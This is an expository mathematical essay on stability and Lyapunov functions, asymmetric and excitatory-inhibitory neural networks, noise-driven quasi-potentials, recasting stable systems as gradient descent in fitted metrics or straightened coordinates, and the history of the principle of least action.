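When the weights are unequal, the network can cycle instead of settling. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight +1, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with weight −1. Neuron 2 then copies neuron 1, while neuron 1 takes the opposite value to neuron 2. Starting from (+1, +1), neuron 1 changes first, giving (−1, +1). Neuron 2 follows, giving (−1, −1). Neuron 1 then changes to give (+1, −1), and neuron 2 returns the network to (+1, +1). In each state, exactly one neuron's value differs from the one its rule gives, so the cycle is the same whether the neurons update in turn, at random or together.

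No function of the state can fall at every step of the cycle. Hopfield's formula gives E = 0 in every state because it multiplies s₁s₂ by the average of the two weights, +1 and −1, whereas the updates depend on each weight separately. According to *Beyond Fixed Points* (2026), such networks usually have no global energy function when their weights are asymmetric, and their long-run behaviour consists of resting states and cycles.

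A network with asymmetric weights can still settle. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) covers the version of the network in which activities vary continuously. Symmetric weights again provide an energy that never rises. The paper also quotes a condition on the weights that gives the network a single globally asymptotically stable state for each constant input, and this condition does not require symmetry. When the weights are asymmetric but meet the condition, a Lyapunov function exists by the converse theorem, though Hopfield's method of constructing one from the weights no longer applies.

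### Excitatory and inhibitory neurons

The connection weights in real brains are not symmetric. According to Dale's law, which Montanari and colleagues describe as well supported for the cortex, a neuron either excites all the neurons it acts on or inhibits all of them. If an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron act on each other, the weights in the two directions therefore have opposite signs.

Hopfield was among the authors of a paper on exactly this case. Seung, Richardson and colleagues (1997), in *Minimax and Hamiltonian Dynamics of Excitatory-Inhibitory Networks*, considered excitatory activities x and inhibitory activities y that obey

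τₓ dx/dt = −x + f(u + Ax − By),
τᵧ dy/dt = −y + g(v + Bᵀx − Cy).

The functions f and g turn a neuron's input into activity, u and v are constant external inputs, and τₓ and τᵧ set how slowly each population responds. The matrices A and C describe influences within each population and are symmetric. B appears in both equations with opposite signs, so the influences between the populations are antisymmetric.

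The damped spiral is the smallest network of this kind. Let x and y each be the activity of a single neuron, measured from its resting level. Let f and g leave their input unchanged, and set A = C = 0, B = 2 and both time constants to 1. The equations become dx/dt = −x − 2y and dy/dt = 2x − y.

Seung and colleagues wrote down a function S, the saddle function, with an odd property: the excitatory activities always move so as to lower it and the inhibitory activities so as to raise it. For the damped spiral,

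S = x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2,

and one can check that dx/dt = −∂S/∂x while dy/dt = +∂S/∂y. S itself may go up or down, depending on which neuron is changing faster. To get a Lyapunov function, they added a multiple of S to a kinetic energy, a term that is zero when the network is at rest and positive when its activities are changing. They then derived conditions under which the total never rises. For the damped spiral the kinetic energy alone is enough. It is half the squared speed, 5(x² + y²)/2, or five times the V we have been using.

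Their worked example is a winner-take-all network, in which several excitatory neurons compete through one shared inhibitory neuron. Each excitatory neuron also excites itself with strength α. The inhibitory time constant, τ, is measured in units of the excitatory one. They proved that the network always settles if α is less than both 2 and 1 + 1/τ. Beyond either limit the resting states are unstable, so the proof covers every case in which the network always settles. With α = 1.5, the network settles if inhibition is as fast as excitation (τ = 1). If inhibition is four times slower (τ = 4), the limit drops to 1.25 and the resting states are unstable. Earlier simulations of such networks with slow inhibition had shown limit cycles.

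### Games in which each player descends its own loss

Sebastian Seung later taught this material at MIT with a comparison to game theory. According to Seung (2005), in *Excitatory-inhibitory networks*, the two populations "behave as if they have opposing goals". One player picks x to make S small, the other picks y to make S large, and each changes its number in the direction that helps it fastest. When S = x²/2 − y²/2, both go straight to zero. When S = xy, the equations are

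dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x,

and the pair circles the origin for ever at a constant distance. Each player is following the slope of its own loss at every moment, and neither gets anywhere. If they move in steps of finite size they do worse and spiral outwards, since a step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². The damped spiral's S contains terms of both kinds, which is why it circles and settles.

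The players' losses need not be opposites. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2025) gives each neuron in an asymmetric network its own energy, which that neuron descends while the others descend theirs. A resting state of such a network can be a Nash equilibrium, where no neuron could lower its energy by changing only its own activity. For the damped spiral, the paper's formula gives x the energy x²/2 + 2xy and y the energy y²/2 − 2xy.

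We now have three descriptions of the same motion. In the first, the whole system minimizes (x² + y²)/2. In the second, x and y are players in a zero-sum game over S. In the third, they have separate losses that don't sum to zero. The last two differ only by terms that don't affect the motion, because adding a function of y alone to x's loss doesn't change its slope in the x direction. We therefore can't tell from the spiral whether the game is zero-sum.

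Every smooth system, stable or not, has a game description. Fixing all the variables but one leaves a one-variable system, which always passes the gradient test, and its potential serves as that variable's loss. Even a chaotic system is then a set of players, each descending its own loss, so having a game description doesn't distinguish one smooth system from another. Betteti and colleagues get more from the description because they tie the losses to the network's wiring and ask when its resting states are equilibria of the game.

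### What noise adds

Give the damped spiral a steady supply of small random kicks, independent in x and y and equally strong. Over a short time Δt each kick has mean zero and variance 2εΔt, where ε is small. The state no longer comes to rest, but over a long time it visits different regions with definite frequencies, and the density of its visits is proportional to

exp(−V/ε), with V = (x² + y²)/2.

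In a large cloud of copies of the system, the descending part of the motion draws copies inwards and the noise spreads them outwards. With this density, the two flows cancel everywhere. The circling part moves copies around circles of constant density, so as many enter any small region as leave it.

This picks out one of the spiral's infinitely many Lyapunov functions, up to an additive constant. It fixes the values of V as well as its ordering of the states. If ε is 0.1, the density at distance 1 from the origin is lower than the density at the origin by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The function log(1 + x² + y²) orders the states the same way but would give the wrong ratio.

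The density does not depend on the speed of rotation, as the formula in *Thermodynamic Concentration Inequalities* (2026) shows for a family of noisy linear spirals that includes this one. Rotation does add a steady current of probability around the origin. A system without any such current obeys detailed balance, meaning that passages from any region to any other are as frequent as passages back, so a film of the noisy motion looks statistically the same in reverse. For linear systems with equal noise in all directions, *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics* (2024) states that detailed balance holds exactly when the system's matrix is symmetric. Symmetry is also the test for a gradient system, so one could test for gradient dynamics in these systems by looking for detailed balance in data.

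For nonlinear systems the density seldom has so simple a formula. In the late 1960s the Soviet mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell began to develop a theory that covers them when the noise is weak. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives its central quantity from the improbability of a path. If the system's own velocity at some state is f and the actual velocity is v, the noise must supply the difference. With kicks of the strength above, the probability that it does so along a whole path is roughly exp(−cost/ε), where

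cost = ¼ ∫ |v − f|² dt.

A path that follows the system's own motion has zero Freidlin–Wentzell action. The quasi-potential of a state is the lowest action of any path from the attractor to that state, however long the path takes.

For a system that splits at right angles, f = −∇V + F, the calculation is short. Zhou and colleagues rearrange the square to give

|v − f|² = |v − ∇V − F|² + 4 dV/dt.

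The last term adds exactly V(x) to the action of any path from the origin to x. The other term is never negative and vanishes if v = ∇V + F, so V is the quasi-potential. Physically, the right angle between F and ∇V means that the circling part of the motion neither helps nor hinders an escape. The most likely escape path reverses the descent but keeps the circling. The damped spiral winds inwards anticlockwise, and its most likely excursions wind outwards, also anticlockwise. In a gradient system, by contrast, the most likely path up is the path down run backwards.

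As the noise strength ε goes to zero, the long-run density of a system with one attractor behaves like exp(−V/ε), where V is the quasi-potential. At finite noise, this formula can be inexact. For example, Zhou and colleagues studied a nonlinear spiral whose quasi-potential, (x² + y²)/2, is the same in all directions, but the density they computed at moderate noise was lopsided.

Where the quasi-potential is smooth, it never rises along the noiseless motion. It can also be used to compare the heights of two attractors. The noiseless motion does not determine which is lower, because no trajectory runs from one to the other. Noise carries the system between them, and Freidlin and Wentzell's theory combines the difficulty of crossing in each direction into one landscape. Yan simulated a model of a resource and its consumers with two stable states. After a small disturbance, the system returned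 to one state about twice as fast as to the other, yet it spent over 64 per cent of its time near the state to which it returned more slowly.

None of this makes V a property of the noiseless system alone. Keep the damped spiral as it is, but let the kicks to x have six times the variance of the kicks to y. The density is now proportional to exp(−V/ε) with

V = (3x² − 2xy + 4y²)/22,

another Lyapunov function for the same spiral. Under equal noise the system visits the neighbourhood of (0, 0.9) more often than that of (1, 0). Under the unequal noise it is the other way round.

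Every quadratic Lyapunov function of the spiral has a noise that would single it out. Write V = ½xᵀPx, and let N be the matrix of variances and covariances of the kicks per unit of time, divided by ε. The long-run density is proportional to exp(−V/ε) exactly when

AᵀP + PA = −PNP.

This is Lyapunov's equation with Q = PNP, so any P that gives a strict Lyapunov function also gives a possible N. For example, x² + 2y² and x² + y²/2, which ranked (1, 0) and (0, 1.2) in opposite orders, correspond to different noise. The noise gives the first function if the kicks to x have twice the variance of the kicks to y and the two tend to have opposite signs. It gives the second if the kicks to y have twice the variance of the kicks to x and the two tend to have the same sign.

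## Rewriting any stable system as gradient descent

The damped spiral fails the test for a gradient system because it never moves in the direction of steepest descent in the ordinary metric. It does in some other metrics, and a change of coordinates can also turn its trajectories into straight lines running downhill. Both methods apply to asymptotically stable systems in general, but both have difficulties at the resting state, and changing coordinates also has difficulties in five dimensions.

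### Choosing a metric to fit the motion

Suppose a walker is descending a slope that faces north-east, and deep snow makes going north much slower than going east. To lose height as fast as possible, she has to head further east than straight downhill. If she measures distance by walking time, that direction is also the steepest.

A metric does the same with a matrix. It assigns to each state a symmetric positive definite matrix M, and the length of a small step s from that state is √(sᵀMs). The identity matrix gives ordinary length. With any other M, steps of one small fixed length usually end on an ellipse instead of a circle. V is lowest at a point where the ellipse just touches a level curve of V. There the perpendicular to the ellipse, which has the direction Ms, is parallel to −∇V, so the steepest step is in the direction −M⁻¹∇V. A system is therefore a gradient system in the metric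 M if its velocity g satisfies

Mg = −∇V.

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012) that such a metric exists whenever V is a strict Lyapunov function with continuous slopes and the velocity depends continuously on the state. The metric is defined at every state where the system is moving. By the converse theorem, every asymptotically stable resting state has such a V, so the motion in its basin is steepest descent everywhere except at the resting state.

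The proof is geometric. Steepest descent crosses the level curves of V at right angles, so the proof constructs a geometry in which the system's velocity does too. V falls along the velocity, so the velocity does not lie along the level curve, and any small step splits into a part along the velocity and a part along the level curve. The proof defines these two directions to be perpendicular. Lengths along the level curve can be measured in any way, while lengths along the velocity are scaled so that steepest descent matches the system's actual speed. Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* repeats the proof in a more general setting.

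Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, write the metric as an explicit formula. Let d = −∇V be the ordinary downhill direction. Since V is falling, dᵀg is positive. Then

M = ddᵀ/(dᵀg) + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g in ordinary geometry. In n dimensions there are n − 1 of them.

Multiplying M by g confirms the formula. The first term gives d(dᵀg)/(dᵀg), which is d, and the other terms vanish because each uᵢ is perpendicular to g. M is also positive definite. For any vector s, sᵀMs is a sum of squares, (dᵀs)²/(dᵀg) + Σᵢ(uᵢᵀs)², which is zero only if s is perpendicular to d and to every uᵢ. Any vector perpendicular to every uᵢ is a multiple of g, and g is not perpendicular to d, so s must be zero. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric that works has this form.

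For the damped spiral, take V = (x² + y²)/2 and the state (1, 0). The velocity is g = (−1, 2) and the downhill direction is d = (−1, 0), so dᵀg = 1. A vector of length one perpendicular to g is u = (2, 1)/√5. Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between the rows, we get

M = (1, 0; 0, 0) + (0.8, 0.4; 0.4, 0.2) = (1.8, 0.4; 0.4, 0.2).

Multiplying this by (−1, 2) gives (−1, 0), as required. The level curve through (1, 0) is a circle with tangent direction (0, 1) at that point, which is perpendicular to the velocity in the new metric.

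### How much the metric distorts

The eigenvalues of this M are about 1.89 and 0.106, and their ratio, the condition number, is about 17.9. A step in the direction M stretches most therefore counts as about 4.2 times as long as an equal step in the direction it stretches least.

No metric can do the job with less distortion. If ψ is the ordinary angle between the velocity and the downhill direction, Shoji and colleagues prove that the smallest possible condition number is

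(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

The best metric has a condition number of 1 when the system already follows ordinary steepest descent. For the spiral, ψ is about 63 degrees, which gives a condition number of 17.9. Replacing the 2s in the spiral's equations with 200s raises it to about 160,000.

When the system moves at 90 degrees to the gradient of V, V is not falling, so no suitable metric exists. This happens to the ball in the bowl each time it reverses direction on the side, so no metric can make its motion steepest descent on energy. The theorem does, however, apply to W, the less familiar function that strictly decreases when b = 1.

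An older way of writing such systems also covers energy. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, by McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, writes the velocity as L∇V, where the matrix L need not be symmetric. For the damped spiral with V = (x² + y²)/2, L is (−1, −2; 2, −1) at every state. The −1s produce the descent and the 2s produce the circling. A symmetric M doesn't show these two parts separately, because the circling becomes part of the definition of distance. For the ball and its energy, L is (0, 1; −1, −b), which is a pure rotation when there is no friction.

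The metric also depends on the choice of Lyapunov function. At the state (1, 1), the spiral's velocity is (−3, 1). This velocity is steepest descent on (x² + y²)/2 under the metric (0.6, 0.8; 0.8, 1.4), and steepest descent on x² + 2y² under the metric (2.1, 4.3; 4.3, 8.9).

The same freedom exists in physics. Bárta considers heat spreading along a rod whose ends are kept at temperature zero. The temperature is a sum of sine waves, and in suitable units the amplitude aₙ of the nth wave decays according to daₙ/dt = −n²aₙ. In the ordinary metric this is steepest descent on ½Σn²aₙ², which measures how uneven the temperature is along the rod. It is also steepest descent on ½Σaₙ², the overall size of the temperature, in a metric that divides the nth squared amplitude by n². The heat equation alone therefore does not determine which quantity the rod is minimizing.

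### Learning rules

In machine learning, steepest descent in a metric other than the ordinary one is called natural gradient descent. The state is the list of a network's adjustable weights, and V is the loss, which measures how badly the network performs. A learning rule determines how the weights change. Shoji and colleagues observe that, by their formula, any learning rule that continuously lowers a loss is natural gradient descent on that loss. They say explicitly that they are not proposing a new learning rule.

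The result also holds for rules that proceed in separate steps, provided the steps are small enough. For random rules, it describes the average update. If the loss itself changes with time, the formula still applies once time is added to the list of weights.

They also allow for temporary setbacks. Suppose that the loss ℒ sometimes rises, but that after a period m it is always lower than it was at the start. Then its average over the period from t to t + m changes at the rate

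[ℒ(t + m) − ℒ(t)]/m,

which is negative. The average is thus a Lyapunov function for the rule, and the formula gives a metric for it. But the function being descended is no longer the original loss. It is the loss averaged over the weights that the rule is about to produce, and one has to run the rule forward to compute it. Wu's Lyapunov function, which adds up the distance from rest over a window of future time, relies on the same device.

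Shoji and colleagues tested the formula on a stable linear system with an asymmetric matrix and on a learning rule called feedback alignment. Backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, finds the gradient of the loss by sending errors backwards through the same weights that carried signals forwards. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains can do this. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random weights instead, so its updates generally differ from the gradient. Shoji and colleagues used it to train a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The loss rose at some steps, but its average declined. They also computed the metric that relates the rule's updates to those of backpropagation.

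The algebra guarantees that the metric exists once the loss is falling, so the empirical finding is that feedback alignment reduces the loss, which earlier researchers had already shown. The size of the distortion is more informative, and it depends on the angle between the update and the gradient. Shoji and colleagues suggest using the inverse of the smallest condition number to measure how similar the two are.

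They also take their result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning, but the mathematics does not establish that. To obtain M, the experimenters computed the true gradient separately and compared it with the update. Feedback alignment uses neither M nor the true gradient.

### Straightening the trajectories

The second method keeps the ordinary metric and relabels the states. Let r be the distance from the origin and θ the angle around it. The damped spiral then obeys dr/dt = −r and dθ/dt = 2. Now replace θ with

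φ = θ + 2 ln r.

The rate of change of φ is 2 + 2(−r)/r, which is zero. If we plot each state at distance r and angle φ, it moves straight towards the origin, and its new position u obeys du/dt = −u. This is steepest descent on |u|²/2.

The relabelling turns each circle around the origin by an amount that depends on its radius. The circle of radius 1 stays as it is, while the circle of radius 0.043 makes one complete turn clockwise. The curved trajectories become straight, and the straight lines that ran into the origin become spirals.

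Ordinary distance in the new coordinates corresponds to a new metric in the old coordinates. At (1, 0) this metric is (5, 2; 2, 1), and multiplying it by the velocity (−1, 2) again gives (−1, 0). The metric has the form that Shoji and colleagues derived, but its condition number, about 34, is not the smallest possible.

This kind of relabelling works for many systems besides the spiral. Grüne, Sontag and Wirth (1999), in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, sketched a general argument that asymptotic stability becomes exponential after a change of coordinates, in every number of dimensions except four. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, filled in the details and added the four-dimensional case. Their proof assumes that the flow is complete, meaning that every trajectory extends over all past and future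 time. A change of coordinates that is continuous in both directions then turns the motion on the whole basin of an asymptotically stable resting state into du/dt = −u.

The proof starts from a smooth Lyapunov function V, which the converse theorem supplies, and one of its level sets, L. Every trajectory in the basin, apart from the one at rest, crosses L exactly once. The point ρ where a trajectory crosses L and the time τ remaining until the crossing therefore identify any moving state x. If the crossing has already happened, τ is negative. As the state moves, ρ stays constant and τ decreases at rate 1.

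L has the shape of a sphere, in a sense that turns out to matter. Let P be a map that matches each point of L with a point of the unit sphere. Then define the new position of x as

u = e^τ P(ρ),

and put the resting state at u = 0. Because τ falls steadily and ρ does not change, u shrinks as e^(−t) along a fixed ray.

For the damped spiral, choose the unit circle as L. A state at distance r reaches the circle after a time ln r, during which its angle increases by 2 ln r. The new distance is therefore e^(ln r) = r and the new angle is θ + 2 ln r, which is the substitution used above. To carry out the construction, we must already know where each trajectory goes and how long it takes, so, like Massera's integral, it gives us no new information about the motion.

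Even the rate of convergence disappears in the new coordinates. The system dx/dt = −x³ approaches zero much more slowly than the spiral does. For positive x, let u = e^(−1/(2x²)), with the opposite sign for negative x and u = 0 at x = 0. Then du/dt = −u, which is exponential decay. The price is an extreme compression near the resting state, where x = 0.1 becomes u ≈ 2 × 10⁻²². (This system is not complete, because its trajectories come in from infinity in a finite time, and the new coordinates fill only the interval from −1 to 1. Kvalheim and Sontag prove a local version of their theorem for such cases.)

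Any two complete, globally asymptotically stable systems with the same number of variables therefore become identical after a suitable change of coordinates. The spiral, the same spiral with 200 in place of 2, and the ball in its idealized bowl all become du/dt = −u in the plane. All three then "minimize |u|²/2" and differ only in the coordinate change that takes each to this form.

### The exception in five dimensions

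Kvalheim and Sontag's coordinates are continuous everywhere. If the flow is smooth, ideally they would also be smooth away from the resting state, as they are for the spiral. That depends on whether the map P from the level set L to the sphere can be smooth. In n dimensions L has n − 1 dimensions, and the question is a version of the Poincaré problem in topology. A smooth P exists for n = 2 and n = 3 by classical results, for n = 4 by Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, and for n = 6 and above by a theorem of Stephen Smale. Perelman's proof came a few years after the 1999 argument, which explains the gap in that argument.

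In five dimensions, L is four-dimensional, and Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that it always matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that the match can always be made smooth too. Kvalheim and Sontag proved that the smooth version of their theorem holds in five dimensions if and only if this conjecture is true.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the accompanying proof, which the proof checker Lean accepted. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the model found two ways to disprove it. One uses invariants that Morrison helped develop, and the other, which Lean checked, uses monopoles, a tool from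 mathematical physics. Kvalheim and Sontag described the conjecture as open before the disproof, and Jongeneel's paper of October 2026 also predates it.

Take an exotic sphere, a four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. By a theorem of the topologist Morris Hirsch, some smooth function V on five-dimensional space has a single lowest point and has this exotic sphere as a level set. The system dx/dt = −∇V, with the gradient taken in the ordinary metric, has an asymptotically stable resting state. Suppose that coordinates which are smooth away from rest turned this system into du/dt = −u. Every ray from the new origin would then cross the level set exactly once, and sliding along the rays would match the exotic sphere smoothly with the ordinary one, which is impossible. So no such coordinates exist, even though the system is already a gradient system.

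Such a V must have a degenerate minimum, because the level sets near a non-degenerate one are nearly ellipsoids and match the ordinary sphere smoothly. The problem therefore doesn't arise for linear systems in five dimensions, or for systems whose linear terms alone would bring them to rest exponentially fast. The continuous version of the theorem still holds in five dimensions, and so does the metric theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, which doesn't require matching a level set with a sphere.

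The disproof also implies that some stable systems in five dimensions cannot be smoothly deformed into each other without losing stability on the way. According to Kvalheim, Jongeneel's *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability* (2024) had shown that outside five dimensions, one can deform the flow of any globally asymptotically stable system into that of any other while keeping the same resting state stable throughout. The flows in between are only guaranteed to be continuous, so they might not come from any differential equation. Kvalheim's results on deforming Lyapunov functions carry over to systems. Smooth deformations through differential equations always exist outside dimensions four and five, and if they always existed in dimension five, the smooth Poincaré conjecture, now disproved, would be true.

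The same holds for Lyapunov functions. As one deforms smoothly into another, the set where the function equals 1 keeps the same smooth type. This set is an ordinary sphere for |x|² and an exotic sphere for Hirsch's function, suitably scaled, so no permitted path connects the two functions.

### What remains at the resting state

The 2012 theorem excludes the resting state, and for the damped spiral the metric cannot be extended continuously to that point. The metric found earlier at (1, 0) is the same all along the positive x-axis, because the velocity and the gradient both grow in proportion to the distance from the origin. On the positive y-axis, the corresponding metric is (0.2, −0.4; −0.4, 1.8). A metric continuous at the origin would have to equal both there, which is impossible because they differ.

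One might hope that a cleverer metric, or another Lyapunov function, would avoid this. Bárta proved that neither can, as long as V is twice differentiable. Near the origin the velocity is Ax, and the gradient of V is approximately Hx, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of V. If a continuous metric had the value M at the origin, then MA would have to equal −H. Let z be an eigenvector of A, possibly with complex entries, and λ its eigenvalue. Then Hz = −λMz. Multiplying on the left by z*, the transposed complex conjugate of z, gives

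z*Hz = −λ z*Mz.

z*Hz and z*Mz are real because H and M are symmetric, and z*Mz is positive, so λ must be real. The spiral's eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, which rules out a continuous metric on any region that contains the origin.

The twisted coordinates have the same problem. A change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions at the resting state preserves the eigenvalues there, so it cannot turn −1 ± 2i into −1. For the spiral, the twist 2 ln r goes to minus infinity as r approaches 0, and the change of coordinates is continuous but not differentiable at the origin. Jongeneel notes that the coordinates that straighten a general stable system are usually not smooth in both directions either.

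The eigenvalues also sort versions of the ball in the bowl. With friction b = 3 they are real, and although the ball fails the test in the ordinary metric, it is a gradient system in another. Take

V = (x² + 2xv + 2v²)/2,  M = (2, 1; 1, 1).

Substitution shows that −M⁻¹∇V is (v, −x − 3v), which is the ball's velocity in the plane of positions and velocities. This M is the same at every state, including the resting state. A suitable constant metric exists whenever the friction b is greater than 2, the level above which the ball returns to rest without oscillating. If b is less than 2, the eigenvalues are complex and no suitable metric is continuous at the resting state. So if the metric must be continuous there, changing it cannot remove the distinction between returning to rest with and without oscillation.

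Bárta, Chill and Fašangová left open the question of when a metric extends to the resting state. Michael Bílý studied this question in a bachelor's thesis, *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points* (2014). Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, found when the metric can be smooth there. For this, given a V with a non-degenerate minimum and under mild smoothness conditions, V must fall wherever the system is moving, and HA must be symmetric. The second requirement is much stricter because it ties a particular function to a particular system.

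The main classical example is a Markov chain, a system that jumps at random among a finite number of states at fixed rates. The probabilities μ of finding it in each state approach a long-run distribution π. As they do, the relative entropy Σμ log(μ/π), which measures how far μ is from π, always falls. But the probabilities follow steepest descent on relative entropy, in a metric that is smooth throughout, only if the chain obeys detailed balance.

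A token that moves clockwise around three boxes, waiting a random time in each, fails this condition. Its probability of being in each box settles at one third, and relative entropy falls throughout. Near the end, the probabilities spiral toward their final values, as in the damped spiral, so no other twice-differentiable function would work either. Here, some real systems count as gradient systems and others don't, because relative entropy was fixed in advance and the metric had to behave well at the resting state.

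### Whether a fitted metric explains anything

Without those two restrictions, the claim that a system follows steepest descent on V in some metric is equivalent to the claim that V falls whenever the system moves. The 2012 theorem proves one direction. The other follows because, if Mg = −∇V, then V changes at the rate −gᵀMg, which is negative. The gradient form is therefore a true redescription of the motion, but it predicts nothing beyond what already follows from V being a strict Lyapunov function.

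In the plane, a metric has three independent entries at each state, and the equation Mg = −∇V imposes only two conditions on them. In n dimensions, there are n(n + 1)/2 entries and n conditions. Because the metric can be chosen separately at each state, there is always enough freedom to match the observed velocity, as long as V is falling. But calculating the metric at a state requires knowing the velocity there, so a metric fitted at a thousand states of an unfamiliar system does not determine how the system will move at the next one.

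Redescriptions can still be useful. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová used theirs to carry over an inequality from the theory of gradient systems, which let them prove a new result on when systems settle. Kvalheim and Sontag point out that some algorithms search data for coordinates in which complicated motion looks linear, and their theorem shows that such coordinates exist. Both redescriptions help mathematicians prove or compute things, whether or not anything in the system measures distance by M.

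A metric lets us predict more of the motion if it has to be the same everywhere, or if it comes from somewhere other than the motion. The damped spiral, for example, can't be described as descending (x² + y²)/2 in a constant metric. The velocities at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to show this, because together they require M⁻¹ to be (1, 2; −2, 1), which is not symmetric. A constant metric does work for the ball with b = 3 and the V given above, and we can use the velocities at two suitable states to predict the velocity at every other state. Natural gradient descent, in its usual form, takes its metric from how strongly each weight affects the network's predictions, so anyone who knows the loss and the network can calculate the next update without having seen the earlier ones.

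## Least action and the idea that nature has purposes

Classical mechanics has a minimum principle about 150 years older than Lyapunov's thesis. It assigns a number, the action, to every path a system might take between two positions, and the system is supposed to take the path with the least action. Two of the people who developed the principle thought it revealed nature's purposes.

### From the action to Newton's law

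Suppose a particle of mass m moves along a line with potential energy U(x). Its Lagrangian is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy,

L = ½mv² − U(x),

and its action is the integral of the Lagrangian over a path that lasts from time 0 to time T:

S = ∫₀ᵀ L dt.

The Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton gave the principle its usual form in 1834. Many paths join the particle's position at time 0 to its position at time T, including paths that no particle would follow. On the real path, the action S is stationary, which means that a small change to the path that keeps these endpoints fixed has no first-order effect on S. Height, for example, is stationary at the bottom of a valley, but also at the top of a hill or on a mountain pass.

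To get Newton's law, change the path from x(t) to x(t) + εη(t), where ε is small and η is zero at both ends. To first order in ε, the action changes by

ε∫(mv dη/dt − (dU/dx)η) dt = −ε∫(m dv/dt + dU/dx)η dt.

The two sides are equal by integration by parts, and the boundary term mvη vanishes because η is zero at the ends. If the bracket on the right differed from zero at some moment, an η concentrated around that moment would make the change nonzero. So the action is stationary exactly when m dv/dt = −dU/dx. This is Newton's law, because −dU/dx is the force. For a general Lagrangian, the same steps give the Euler–Lagrange equation,

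d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x.

A Lyapunov function V has a value at each state and decreases over time. The action has a value only for a whole path, and the principle of least action compares the real path with imagined ones, so no quantity has to decrease while the particle moves. A ball in a frictionless bowl rolls back and forth forever and has no strict Lyapunov function, yet every stretch of its motion makes the action stationary.

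### Light and the quickest path

In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light passing from air into water bends as it would if it took the quickest path. The physicist Richard Feynman later compared the light to a lifeguard who runs some way along the beach before swimming, because running is faster. René Descartes had already derived the same law of refraction by comparing light to moving balls, without mentioning where the light ends up.

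*Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (McDonough 2009) describes two objections that Descartes's followers had to Fermat. They believed that light travels faster in denser materials, in which case the bent path would not be the quickest. They also knew that light reflected in a concave mirror can take the longest path. For example, put a lamp and an eye on a diameter of a hemispherical mirror of radius 1, each 0.6 from the centre. The path of light that reflects at the bottom of the mirror is 2.33 long, but a path by way of a point 30 degrees further round would be only 2.27.

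Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz met both objections with what he called the most determined path. He multiplied the length of each part of the path by the resistance of the material and required the total to be stationary, whether or not it was a minimum. In the 1740s Pierre Louis Maupertuis used speed times distance instead, because he too believed that light is faster in water than in air.

Let i and r be the angles that the ray makes with the perpendicular to the surface in air and in water. Minimizing time gives

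sin i / sin r = (speed in air)/(speed in water),

while minimizing speed times distance gives the same formula with the speeds exchanged. The measured ratio is about 1.33. So either light is a third faster in air and saves time, or it is a third faster in water and saves action. The path of the ray fits both accounts equally well. Only in the mid-nineteenth century did physicists settle the matter, by showing that light is faster in air.

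### Nature's budget

Maupertuis extended his principle from light to all bodies. The action of a body was ∫mv ds, its mass times its speed added up over the distance travelled, and he called this quantity "the true expense of Nature". The principle expressed a final cause, meaning an end for the sake of which things happen: the Creator had arranged for nature to achieve its effects as economically as possible. Leonhard Euler found an equivalent principle independently in 1744 and hoped that someone would derive it from final causes. (Their principle compares paths with the same energy, whereas Hamilton's compares paths with the same duration.)

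Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that this picture collapsed because nobody could give it a consistent mathematical form. Since ds = v dt, the action ∫mv ds equals ∫mv² dt, and mv² was the quantity that Leibniz thought nature conserves. Critics could therefore ask whether nature used as little of this quantity as possible or kept it constant. Jean d'Alembert complained that one could combine space and time in any way one liked and call the result action.

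The principle also didn't cover everything Maupertuis wanted it to. A balanced lever doesn't move, so its action is zero and can't be used to find where it balances. Maupertuis wrote separate versions of the principle for levers and for collisions, each minimizing a different quantity. Euler tried to prove that the versions for rest and for motion were equivalent. His proof assumed that nature intends to be sparing, but the quantity it minimized was a constant minus the action, so the action itself was a maximum. He replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself", which undermined his assumption that nature intends to be sparing.

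Veldman finds that Euler effectively stopped defending the principle after 1753 and did not mention purposes in a popular letter about it in 1760. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle into general form, regarded it as a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

### When the action is least

The frictionless ball in the bowl shows how little the word "least" tells us about a motion. In the earlier units, its Lagrangian is ½v² − ½x² and one full swing takes 2π. Add εη to its path, with η = sin(πt/T). The action then changes by exactly

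(ε²T/4)(π²/T² − 1).

For T less than π, or half a swing, this is positive, and so is the change for every other η, so the real path has the least action. For T greater than π, the change is negative, so the altered path has less action than the real one. A rapid wiggle, such as sin(nπt/T) with n large, still raises the action. The real path is therefore at a saddle point, like a mountain pass that is lowest in some directions and highest in others. The ball rolls the same way whether we stop the clock at T = 3 or T = 4, but it takes the path of least action only in the first case.

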